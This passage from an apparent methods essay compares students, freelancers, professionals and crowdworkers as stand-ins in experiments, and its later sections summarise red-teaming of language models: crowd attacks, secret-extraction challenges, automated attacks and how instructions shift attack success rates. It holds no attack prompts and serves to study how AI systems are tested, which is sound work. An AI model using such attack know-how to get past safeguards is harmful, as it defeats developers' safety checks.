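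Several features of the experiment favoured the students. They had attended two training sessions on fixing bugs, and the Pac-Man task came in the fifth session. They also received bonus marks for taking part, whereas the professionals got no reward. The researchers interrupted the professionals three times with messages that imitated a customer or manager asking how many bugs were left. These interruptions made the professionals' test more like a working day but less like the students' test.

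The result also varied between offices. The students clearly outperformed the professionals at two offices, where the professionals averaged about seven and ten years of experience. At the third, where they averaged two and a half years and nearly half had a master's degree in computing, there was no significant difference. That office had only 11 participants, so the comparison is imprecise, and Romano and colleagues offer seniority and education only as possible explanations. They conclude that a realistic setting may matter more than professional participants. Their experiment cannot establish that because the participants and the setting changed together, so a difference between students and professionals could reflect either.

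### Who stores passwords safely

The best evidence on which claims about students also hold for professionals comes from a series of experiments on storing passwords. A well-built website stores hashes of its users' passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. Before hashing a password, the program adds a random string called a salt, so that a thief cannot look up stolen hashes in a ready-made list of hashes of common passwords.

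*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) asked 20 computer science students to program the registration function of a university social network. A follow-up, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, brought the total to 40. The researchers told half of the students to store passwords securely. They told the others that the study was about the usability of a programming interface, and did not mention security. They also had half of the students use the Spring framework, which has built-in support for storing passwords, and half use JavaServer Faces, which leaves the work to the programmer.

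Two of the 20 students without the prompt attempted a secure solution, and neither succeeded. Of the 20 who received the prompt, 14 attempted one and 12 succeeded. Of the 28 students whose code was insecure, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer.

In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer, to see how people behave when they think they have a real employer. They hired 43 freelancers online to finish a site for sharing sports photos, and left one out of the main analysis because he suspected it was a study. In *Replication* (2020), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew from the start that it was research. The table shows the number of secure solutions. For the fake start-up experiment, this is based on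 each freelancer's first submission.

| Participants | Secure with prompt | Secure without prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 60 points |
| Freelancers who thought it was a job | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) | 43 points |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 (68%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 44 points |

The freelancers who believed the start-up was real did no better than those who knew about the study, and Danilova and colleagues concluded that the deception had no large effect. The two experiments also differed in recruitment and frameworks, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deception. Still, the result makes the students' excuse less convincing. Freelancers' self-reports were also unreliable. Of the 30 who said they store passwords securely without being asked, 14 had first submitted insecure code.

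The last group was 36 developers employed by companies. In *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), a doctoral thesis that brings the experiments together, Naiakshina reports that these developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students. They also chose better hashing settings than the students or freelancers. Testing only students would therefore have underestimated the security of company developers' code.

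Asking for security made secure code significantly more common among students, freelancers and company developers, so at least the direction of the effect carried over from students to professionals. The Spring framework also helped both students and company developers. An employer could have learned from the students alone to ask for security explicitly and choose a framework that provides it.

The size of the prompt's effect is less certain. The difference was 60 percentage points for students and 43 for the freelancers who thought they had a job, but with about 20 people in each condition, the margin of error on the 43 is around 27 points, so the effect could be the same size in both groups or much larger in one of them. The result of zero out of 20 also doesn't show that students never think of security unprompted. If one student in ten did, a sample of 20 would still contain none about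 12% of the time.

The two groups also made some different mistakes. Eight freelancers used Base64 to protect passwords, but Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data in a limited set of characters, and anyone can reverse it in a moment. One of them said it was very tough to decrypt. No student used Base64 this way, but some students confused storing passwords safely with sending them safely, which no freelancer did. This is a problem for red-teaming because a list of failures compiled from one group can omit a common failure in another, even when the two groups perform about equally well overall.

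In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (2022), Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith recommend using computer science students as participants in studies of relative behaviour, such as which of two tools leads to safer code. The password experiments support that advice for password tasks. But they tested large effects, and students and professionals would be more likely to rank two good tools differently if the difference between the tools were small.

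### Judging how serious a flaw is

Red-teaming also requires judging how severe a discovered flaw is. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) tested this skill in 73 people: 35 computing students with no security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals. Each had 90 minutes to assess 30 software vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard that divides severity into questions such as how difficult the attack is and whether it exposes confidential data. The researchers compared the answers with those of the committee that maintains the standard.

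Security knowledge improved accuracy. The untrained students misjudged the difficulty of the attack 47% of the time, compared with 35% for both the security students and the professionals. The professionals had a clear advantage over the security students on only one of the seven questions, whether the attack works only if a user does something, such as opening a file. They got it wrong 28% of the time, compared with 45% for both groups of students.

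Allodi and colleagues say they cannot conclude that security students and professionals perform equally. The groups were small, and none of the participants had used this version of the scoring system, so the professionals could not rely on habit. The researchers suspect that students catch up under these conditions, much as they did with test-driven development. The benchmark is also a committee's opinion, based on the same standard that participants had just learned. In real work, professionals would have more information than a short description and might use it better than students would.

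Among the 13 professionals who described their backgrounds, different kinds of experience helped with different questions. Those who knew more about attack techniques had 58% lower odds of misjudging an attack's difficulty, which would cut a 35% error rate to about 18%. Years in the job made no clear difference on that question, but each additional year reduced the odds of error by 14% on the question about user action and by 20% on the question about what access the attacker needs. These figures are rough because the group was so small, but they suggest that "a security professional with six years' experience" is too vague a description of a tester.

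### Are students a fair simplification?

Davide Falessi and colleagues (2018) defended the use of students in software experiments. They collected opinions from 65 specialists in such experiments, condensed the opinions into 14 statements and asked 27 specialists how far they agreed. According to Romano and colleagues, the study concluded that students are a justifiable simplification of reality in laboratory experiments, provided that researchers know which part of the developer population their students represent. The survey measured researchers' opinions, not whether results from students hold for professionals.

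In one of four commentaries the journal published in reply, Dag Sjøberg and Gunnar Bergersen agreed that reviewers should not reject a paper merely because its participants were students. But they worried that skill can change which tool works better, so the tool that does better in an experiment on people of low to medium skill may be the wrong one for industry. They had already found an example among 65 professionals, which Feitelson's review includes. The less skilled found it easier to debug recursive code (code that calls itself) than code that uses a loop, while the more skilled did equally well on both.

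The commentary also explains why published comparisons disagree so much. The skills of students and professionals overlap, and researchers usually compare small convenience samples, so a study can find either group ahead or no difference. If professionals were better on average by half a standard deviation and both groups were equally varied, a randomly chosen student would beat a randomly chosen professional 36% of the time. In random samples of ten from each group, the students would have the higher average about 13% of the time.

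Chance alone would rarely put students ahead in larger random samples. With 62 students and 42 professionals, as in the Pac-Man experiment, it would do so less than 1% of the time. But volunteers are not a random sample. If the students who sign up are half a standard deviation better than the average student, the gap between the groups disappears, and if they are a full standard deviation better, the students come out ahead. The Pac-Man result is therefore more likely to come from who took part and how they were tested than from chance.

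Feitelson proposes measuring what participants can do instead of asking whether they are students. There are good reasons to do this. In Allodi and colleagues' study, the two groups of students differed more from each other than the trained students did from the professionals. Many students have worked as programmers, and in a 2015 survey of about 20,000 developers, 48% had no university degree in computer science. An experiment on understanding software diagrams, with 12 students and nine professionals, found that years of experience mattered more than professional status. But eight of the professionals also counted as experienced and eight of the students as novices, so the experiment could barely separate the two effects.

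Basili and Selby sorted their participants by expertise as well as by status, and found more consistent differences between students and professionals than between levels of expertise. This may be because they judged expertise from grades, years of experience and managers' opinions instead of testing it. In the fake start-up experiment, neither years of Java programming nor previous experience of storing passwords had a detectable effect on the security of freelancers' code, but company developers were better than freelancers at choosing secure settings. Job titles may reflect differences in training, habits and colleagues that years of experience do not measure. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies* (Naiakshina, Horstmann and Serafini, 2024) also describes the corporate environment as a significant influence on how developers handle security.

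Measuring skill properly is also hard. One validated test of programming skill has 12 tasks and takes several hours, longer than many experiments. Asking people to rate themselves is quicker, but the results are mixed. In one study, participants' ratings of their own programming experience had a correlation of 0.54 with their performance on ten tasks, compared with 0.36 for years of programming. In another, self-rated expertise had a correlation of almost zero with effectiveness. Feitelson still considers self-assessment a reasonable option for now, though more because of the problems with the alternatives than because of confidence in self-assessment.

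On balance, measured skill is a better guide than the label "student" when the measure is close to the task, as knowledge of attack techniques was for judging attacks. Years of experience are a poor substitute for measured skill. But skill doesn't account for every difference between students and professionals, who also differ in their working conditions and in what they stand to gain or lose.

### From professional testers to intruders

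Hiring professionals removes one objection to stand-ins, but professionals may still behave differently from criminals. The Tularosa study used professional red-teamers as substitutes for attackers to test cyber deception, in which defenders plant decoys on a network, such as fake machines that look worth breaking into. More than 130 red-teamers spent two days trying to penetrate a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that deception might be in use. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, reported that decoys combined with the warning had the greatest effect on the red-teamers' behaviour.

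Ferguson-Walter and colleagues present the study as evidence about how deception affects cyber attackers. Their participants had the right skills, but the study had no group of real intruders for comparison, so applying its results to real attackers requires an assumption that the two groups behave alike. That assumption is fairly safe when predicting whether a decoy will be convincing, since a good decoy looks the same to anybody with the same tools and training. It is less safe when predicting what people do once they suspect a trap. A red-teamer has agreed to two days' work and loses nothing by touching a decoy. A thief might move on to an easier victim, in which case the study would understate the benefit of the warning. A spy who needs information from that particular network might slow down and come back a month later, which a two-day exercise could not record.

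None of the comparisons between students and professionals tested a difference in motive of this kind. Everyone in them was trying to do what the researchers asked. The fake start-up experiment came closest to testing incentives, by offering some freelancers €100 and others €200. Among those whose job description asked for secure storage, 11 of the 31 offered €100 accepted, as did 14 of the 20 offered €200. The amount paid had no detectable effect on whether the code was secure, although the sample was too small to rule one out. It had a clearer effect on who took the job, and real attackers also select themselves by what they expect to gain.

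Developers could still use this design to find out whether skill changes the effect of a safeguard, by giving the same attack task to students, trained security students and professionals, with and without the safeguard. They would need evidence from criminals themselves to learn whether criminals would try at all and how long they would keep trying.

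## Students, online workers and decision-makers compared on choices and opinions

Judging a chatbot's answer draws on taste and opinion as well as skill, so programming experiments are only a partial guide to raters. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have debated for decades whether students and paid online participants can stand in for the wider public in studies of opinions and choices. Separating levels from treatment effects makes the debate easier to follow. A level is the amount of an outcome in a group, such as the share of people who support a law. If researchers show half the group an argument against the law, the resulting change in support is a treatment effect. Two groups can differ widely in their support for the law and still respond to the argument in the same way.

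### Complaints about narrow samples

The best-known criticism of relying on student samples is David Sears's 1986 article about "college sophomores in the laboratory". Sears argued that social psychologists had based their view of human nature largely on students, whose attitudes are less settled than those of older adults. Students may therefore be easier to persuade, and researchers who study only students may overestimate how easily people change their minds. Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, point out that Sears made a conceptual argument and offered no evidence that student samples had led researchers to wrong conclusions.

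In *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, Peterson (2001) compared students with other adults by combining 30 earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). They covered 65 psychological and behavioural relationships and more than 350,000 people. The effects among students frequently differed from those among other adults in both direction and size, with no systematic pattern. This is a strong reason not to assume that effects found in one group hold for the other. However, meta-analyses pool studies that use different procedures, so some of the differences may come from the procedures instead of the people.

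Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, extended the complaint from students to whole societies. Behavioural scientists make broad claims about human psychology from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Where good comparisons across cultures exist, these people are often outliers, in areas including visual perception and the sense of fairness. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion had no effect on San foragers in the Kalahari.

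Some cultural differences may come from how people understand the task. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that this explains much of the cultural variation in economic games, in which players decide how to share money. Similarly, if raters in two countries score the same answer differently for politeness, they may have different standards or may have understood the question differently. Clearer instructions would remove the difference only if it came from a misunderstanding.

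### Wool buyers and students in an auction

*Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014) reviews economics experiments on children, the elderly, representative samples, professionals, and even rats and pigeons. Most qualitative results, such as the direction behaviour shifts when conditions change, held across these populations, and almost all the differences were quantitative. Fréchette had earlier surveyed 13 papers that tested economic theories on both undergraduates and professionals using standard laboratory procedures.

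One of these, by Burns (1985), compared nine economics students with nine experienced wool buyers over 15 auctions. Each participant could buy two units of an identical good and paid a penalty for any unit they failed to buy. The wool buyers bid up to the full value of their first unit and up to the value of their second plus the penalty. The students did much the same on the first day, but then learned to trade closer to the price that economic theory predicts, and they made far more money than the wool buyers.

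Interviews helped explain why. Prices fell sharply during each auction, but seven of the nine wool buyers said they hadn't noticed. In their own trade, wool lots vary in quality, so a lower price may only mean worse wool, and the buyers had learned to ignore price changes within a day. That habit put them at a disadvantage in these auctions because every unit was the same.

The students' profits would have been a poor guide to the professionals'. But when Burns changed demand from one week to the next, both groups changed their bids in the expected direction. The two groups also had different incentives, which makes the comparison imperfect. The students had to write an essay about the exercise for 10% of their final assessment, while the wool buyers competed to be named the best trader.

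Michèle Belot and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern with students and other residents of Oxford. In one game, each player chose how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefited the whole group. Students contributed less than the other residents. Over ten rounds, contributions fell at a similar rate in both groups, and by the last round the difference was no longer statistically significant.

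Misunderstanding may account for part of such a gap. Fréchette notes that in every game, a smaller percentage of non-students than students understood the instructions, and a player who gives money away by mistake looks generous. In a separate study of choices between lotteries, about 35% of a representative sample made at least one inconsistent choice, compared with 16–18% of students. A representative pool of raters might likewise produce noisier data than a pool of students, even though it better matches the target population.

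An experiment in Denmark with 100 students and 253 other adults found no significant difference in their average willingness to take risks or to wait for money. However, students generally do better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, found this in data from 118 studies.

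Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv compared a survey of about 90% of undergraduates at Caltech, a highly selective university, with surveys of a representative US sample and of online workers. According to an American Economic Association summary, they concluded that the campus laboratory is "generally reliable for gaining general insights into human behavior". One such insight might be that people who take more risks also tend to be more overconfident. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that Caltech students take as many risks as everybody else.

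### Whether people act the same outside the laboratory

Even the right participants may choose differently outside the laboratory. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that generosity in experiments depends partly on the setting. Participants know that researchers are watching, the stakes are usually small, and the task lacks its everyday context. In one of List's experiments, sports-card dealers who received a generous offer in laboratory-style sessions tended to supply a better card. In the marketplace, where dealers did not know about the study, those from out of town were much less generous in return.

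Colin Camerer replied that laboratory results usually hold in the field if researchers match the two settings closely, and that a reanalysis of the card dealers' data gave only weak support for the difference. Levitt and List want evidence that a laboratory result applies elsewhere before anyone relies on it. Camerer sees no reason to single out the laboratory, because a field study also takes place in one setting and may not apply to another.

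Being watched probably affects choices most when they have a moral side, as many ratings do. Raters know that a company will see their judgments, so they may mark down a crude joke they would enjoy in private. If this lowers the scores of all crude jokes equally, the company can still learn which crude joke people find funniest, but not whether users would prefer a crude joke to a clean one.

Participants in experiments also have less choice than people elsewhere. In studies of political messages, they generally have to watch or read whatever the researchers give them. When Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson (2008) let people choose whether to receive a message, its effects were much weaker. Druckman and Kam consider this lack of choice a much greater threat to such studies than the use of students. Raters are also supposed to read both answers to the end, while a user can stop after the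 first sentence.

### When a missing trait misleads

Egami and Hartman's condition implies that an unusual sample distorts a treatment effect only if the effect depends on a trait that is more or less common in the sample than in the target population. Druckman and Kam use simulations to show how this applies to student samples.

Their example uses Sears's point about unsettled attitudes. Let *Z* measure how firm someone's opinion is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and suppose that a persuasive message changes the opinion by

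effect = 5 − 5*Z*.

The message moves people with no firm opinion (*Z* = 0) by 5 points and has no effect on people whose opinion is completely firm (*Z* = 1). If 90% of students have *Z* = 0 and 10% have *Z* = 1, the average effect among students is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 points. The average effect is 2.5 points in the general public, where *Z* averages 0.5, and 0.5 points among delegates to a party convention, 90% of whom have completely firm opinions. The student experiment overstates the effect on the public by 80%.

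A researcher who measures *Z* can avoid this mistake by estimating how the effect changes with *Z*. In simulations with 200 people per sample, Druckman and Kam recovered the correct formula, on average, whether they sampled the students, the public or the delegates. They conclude that student samples mislead only when researchers overlook the relevant trait or when it hardly varies in the sample. They think critics of student samples should have to say which trait matters and why.

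The argument is sound, but an estimate that is right on average can still be too imprecise to be useful. Only 20 of the 200 students have firm opinions, and about ten of them see the message. The margin of error on the effect among these 20 is nearly 0.9 standard deviations of opinion, so even a large effect could look like no effect. Researchers also cannot tell from a sample with people only at the two extremes whether the effect changes steadily in between.

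Pools of raters can be even narrower. Only two of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey had no college degree, far too few to show whether plain language matters more to people without a degree.

Students may be less unusual than critics assume. Druckman and Kam compared students with the rest of the adult population in a 2006 US survey and found no detectable difference in average partisanship, ideology or social trust. Students did differ in political knowledge, attendance at religious services and where they got their news. For AI ratings, different traits might matter, such as experience with chatbots or knowledge of the question's subject.

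### The same experiments on national and online samples

Repeating an experiment with identical procedures is a cleaner test than Peterson's, because only the participants change. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) analyses 27 survey experiments that researchers ran first on nationally representative US samples and then on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most tested whether information or arguments changed people's social and political attitudes.

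Earlier work had shown that average treatment effects were similar in national and online samples. To find out why, Coppock and colleagues split the participants by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, then made 393 comparisons between a group in a national sample and the same group online. The treatment effects differed significantly in 59 comparisons, or 15%, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. None of the comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions. Of the 156 effects that were significant in the national samples, 118 were also significant online.

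Coppock and colleagues conclude that most of these treatments affected everybody by about the same amount. Within an experiment, the effects on different groups clustered around the average. The groups that seemed to respond most strongly in the national sample were mostly different from those that did so online, which suggests that many of the apparent differences between groups were noise. A convenience sample may therefore give a good estimate of an average effect but a poor indication of who responds most.

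The groups were often small, so the experiments could have missed moderate differences between them. The paper's headline figure of 101,745 survey responses counts some people more than once and includes others who were not in the relevant experiment. According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, the analyses used only 69,599 observations. Coppock and colleagues expect that larger samples would reveal more differences, but not large ones. They stress that all the participants were US residents answering questions online, and that they did not study whether the treatments and outcomes resembled anything outside the survey.

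### Politicians, officials and the public

Joshua Kertzer (2022) asked whether members of the public can stand in for political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer compared 162 treatment effects from 26 studies that ran the same experiment on both groups. After a correction for the number of tests, the effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 cases, or 12%.

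The agreement looks weaker in Guntermann and Lenz (2022), *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, which removed placebo tests and non-political outcomes and combined similar treatments. These changes raised the share of treatments with significantly different effects on elites and the public to 21 of 90, or 23%. The share was higher among treatments that had a significant effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and 12 of those (43%) had a significantly different effect on elites. Only 30 significantly affected elites, and 19 of those (63%) had a significantly different effect on the public.

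A treatment that nobody notices has no effect on either group, so the match between them is poor evidence that elites and the public would respond alike to one that does affect them. However, the 43% and 63% probably exaggerate the differences. In small samples, effects inflated by chance are more likely to reach significance, and an inflated effect in one group is more likely to look different from the effect in the other. So few treatments worked that the true share remains uncertain.

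Elites and the public differ on some important questions. In one experiment on political violence, members of the public thought voters would reject candidates who supported violence, while elites thought, if anything, that supporting it might help a candidate. A researcher who used the public's answers to predict those of elites would have got the direction wrong.

Kertzer also compared the opinions of elites and the public without any experimental treatment, using 1,504 matched foreign policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjusting for demographic differences. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87, even without this adjustment, among people in the experiments who received no treatment. Bram likewise found that local politicians, state legislators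 and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

Opinion levels can therefore be similar too, but a high correlation does not make them equal. If elites were 20 percentage points more favourable than the public on every question, the correlation would be perfect, but the majority of elites would still disagree with the majority of the public on many questions.

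In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Kertzer attributes many of the gaps in attitudes between elites and the public to demographic differences rather than elites' expertise. A developer who hires doctors or lawyers as raters for their knowledge may therefore also get opinions typical of their age, sex and education. Reweighting can correct for some of this if the pool is varied enough.

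### Why ratings may be a harder case

The comparisons with identical procedures support the rule of thumb that the direction of a treatment effect often carries over between groups, even when levels do not. In *Students as surrogates for managers*, Trottier and Gordon repeated a financial reporting experiment with students in place of senior managers. The two groups' answers differed significantly but led to the same conclusion. Similarly, Basil warns in *Student Samples in Research* against using students to describe the population, but accepts them more readily when researchers have good reason to think that the mechanism does not vary between people.

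The rule may look more reliable than it is because of the questions researchers choose. A survey experiment for a national sample needs a treatment that almost any adult can understand in a few minutes, which excludes many cases where knowledge or experience would change the response. Some studies in Kertzer's collection tested psychological biases that researchers already knew affected both elites and the public. When Guntermann and Lenz left these out, the share of treatments with different effects on the two groups rose from 23% to 30%.

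Researchers who look for differences between samples tend to find less agreement. In 20 experiments that Kevin Mullinix and colleagues repeated on Mechanical Turk, the correlation between the online and national results was 0.75. Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine (2014) studied treatments that they expected to affect some groups more than others, and the correlation between the results from their two samples was 0.41.

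Rating data contain both levels, such as the average score raters give a model, and treatment effects, such as the change in that score when a developer adds sources to a random half of the answers. The survey experiments give some reason to expect that adding sources would move users' scores in the same direction as raters' scores. That expectation is weaker if the value of sources depends on a trait that is rare among raters, such as having no time to check the sources.

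Preference data are harder to classify because they resemble both treatment effects and opinions. Choosing between answers A and B is a comparison, but the share of people who prefer A is also an opinion, like the share who prefer one of two policies, and it can differ between groups for the same reasons. A seven-point gap between raters and users doesn't change which answer wins if 80% of raters and 73% of users prefer A, but it does if the figures are 55% and 48%. Results this close are likely to be common when both answers come from the same model.

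## Comparing crowdworkers, experts, contest entrants and automated attackers

Red-teaming results differ a good deal between red teams. But the instructions, pay, time limit and definition of success usually change along with the attackers, and few studies have varied one of these while holding the others fixed.

### A crowd of 324

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the most fully documented crowd exercise. Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. The instructions suggested a few topics, asked for creativity and discouraged obvious profanity, but did not define harm. Each worker wrote down a plan and then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns, picking the more harmful of two replies at every turn. At the end, the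 worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The assistant ran on one of several models, assigned at random, and workers did not know which.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Roughly 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The data therefore mostly reflect what those 50 people thought to try. Some workers were also much better at the task than others. Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis with adjustments for the most prolific workers and for differences in ability, and the main comparisons between models held up. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types did not. An unrepresentative group was good enough for comparing models, as it was for the comparisons in many of the experiments with students.

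Pay affected what the workers produced. On Mechanical Turk, they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Faster workers earned more, so some wrote one template and changed a word or two each time. Real attackers have no reason to pad their numbers like this. Because of these near-copies, the total of 38,961 attacks overstates how many different things the crowd tried, and any average over the attacks gives extra weight to the templates.

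Only 115 of the 324 workers answered a survey about their backgrounds. About two-thirds of the respondents had a college degree, twice the share among US adults, and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not check whether people of different backgrounds attacked differently or had more success. It also could not tell how many of the 50 prolific workers had answered. If none did, the respondents made less than a fifth of the attacks.

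People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers hired through Upwork read each of 1,000 sampled conversations and scored it on the attackers' scale. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 across the reviewers and the original attacker. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. For some attacks, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers had the expertise to judge the answer.

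The crowdworkers also missed some types of attack. No crowdworker asked for harmful code, although part of the models' training data was Python. When Anthropic's staff tried the models informally, they found successful types of attack that appear nowhere in the crowdworkers' data. This is good evidence that one group can make tens of thousands of attempts and still miss attacks that another group finds.

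It is weaker evidence about why the staff and the crowd differed. The staff knew the models well and weren't working through a paid task. The instructions may also have narrowed what the crowd tried. Their examples covered stereotypes, offensive remarks, help with crimes and extremist views, but did not mention code. In the reviewed sample, the five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Anthropic also encouraged workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, which protected them from distress. The mix of topics therefore partly reflects what workers were comfortable discussing, whereas a criminal's choice of topic depends on the crime.

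### Contests and the people who enter them

Contests attract people who enjoy breaking things and may be more skilled than a typical crowdworker. Entrants in the 2023 DEF CON exercise took short, timed turns, which made their effort roughly equal and would have made differences between groups of entrants easier to interpret.

Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode, has no time limit, and its challenges include getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried, so a company could truthfully report either figure as the success rate.

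Some users wrote programs to send their attacks. When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. The paper's abstract says that 5.2% of users automated, but that figure matches the share of user–challenge pairs that involved automation (347 of about 6,630).

The 22-percentage-point difference may not be entirely due to automation, because users chose whether to automate. People who can write such a program probably know more about language models than those who can't, and they care enough about the challenge to spend time on it, so they might have done better by hand too.

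Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so automation is more common on hard challenges. This would make automation look less effective than it is. Comparing users within each challenge removes the problem, and automated attacks still did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on several of these only one or two people had automated.

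The way the researchers classified sessions also complicates the comparison. They labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a trained classifier and language models to sort the rest. Someone who gave up after three prompts therefore counts as a manual failure, while an hour of failed manual attempts doesn't count as one if the person later returned with a program. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 mixed the two approaches, so the comparison is partly between people who gave up and people who kept trying. Quick manual successes bias the results in the opposite direction, which makes the net bias hard to guess.

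Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, so repetition alone could explain part of their advantage. To measure what automation itself adds, a researcher would have to give the tools to a random half of the users.

On one Crucible challenge, nine of the 16 people who automated their attacks succeeded, while all 17 who worked by hand failed. Whatever the reason for the difference, a developer who watched only the manual users would have concluded that the defence held.

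Contest results also depend on whom the organisers count. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. That 34% is about 74 people, or 15% of everyone who registered. Neither the 34% nor the 15% is an estimate of the share of real attackers who could defeat the last defence.

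Few studies have had experts and lay people attack the same AI model with the same instructions and time, but a cybersecurity contest offers a partial substitute. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared entrants by their self-reported expertise in AI and in "capture the flag" contests, where players solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. Of those who reported neither kind of expertise, 15% completed more than one challenge, compared with 91% of those who knew a lot about AI but little about such contests.

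Experience predicted skill poorly. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended no more than two earlier contests, just as years of programming experience often failed to predict performance. The puzzles were not attacks on an AI model, so the study is weak evidence of how much experts and beginners would differ in a red-teaming exercise. Still, the result is a reason to ask red-teamers what they know about language models as well as how long they have worked in security.

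### How much comes from the instructions

Experts and crowdworkers rarely get the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. It found 13 differences in set-up, including the length of the instructions, whether they defined harm, how much time attackers had and how success was measured. Human sessions lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security professionals, who attacked computer systems instead of a chatbot. The professionals earned $200 an hour, more than ten times the about $15 an hour that Anthropic guaranteed its crowdworkers.

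Feffer and colleagues replaced human red-teamers with a language model to isolate the effect of instructions. They took instructions from five exercises with human red-teamers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. The model rewrote each set of instructions for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, then wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions. The researchers ran every attack against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable responses, and a single language-model judge scored them all.

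| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm sought | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The attacker had the same knowledge, skill and motives throughout. Two red teams with interchangeable members could therefore differ by seven points if only one team received examples.

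This evidence is limited despite the 20,812 attacks, because only two of the five original instructions contained examples and only two contained definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two documents and three others, which also differ in other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately varied the level of detail, which made a difference of only about two points overall. Even that difference is not purely due to wording, because a more detailed instruction asks for a different harm. On one well-guarded model, success at eliciting physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.3% when the instructions named a specific harm, such as making the poison ricin, instead of physical harm in general.

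The overall effect of instructions was moderate. In the statistical model, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the area of harm multiplied them by 1.24. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded, and adding the target model, area of harm and original document raised this to about 10%. A five- or ten-point difference between two red teams with different instructions is therefore weak evidence about the people in them, though a 50-point difference would probably need an explanation other than instructions, such as skill, time or access.

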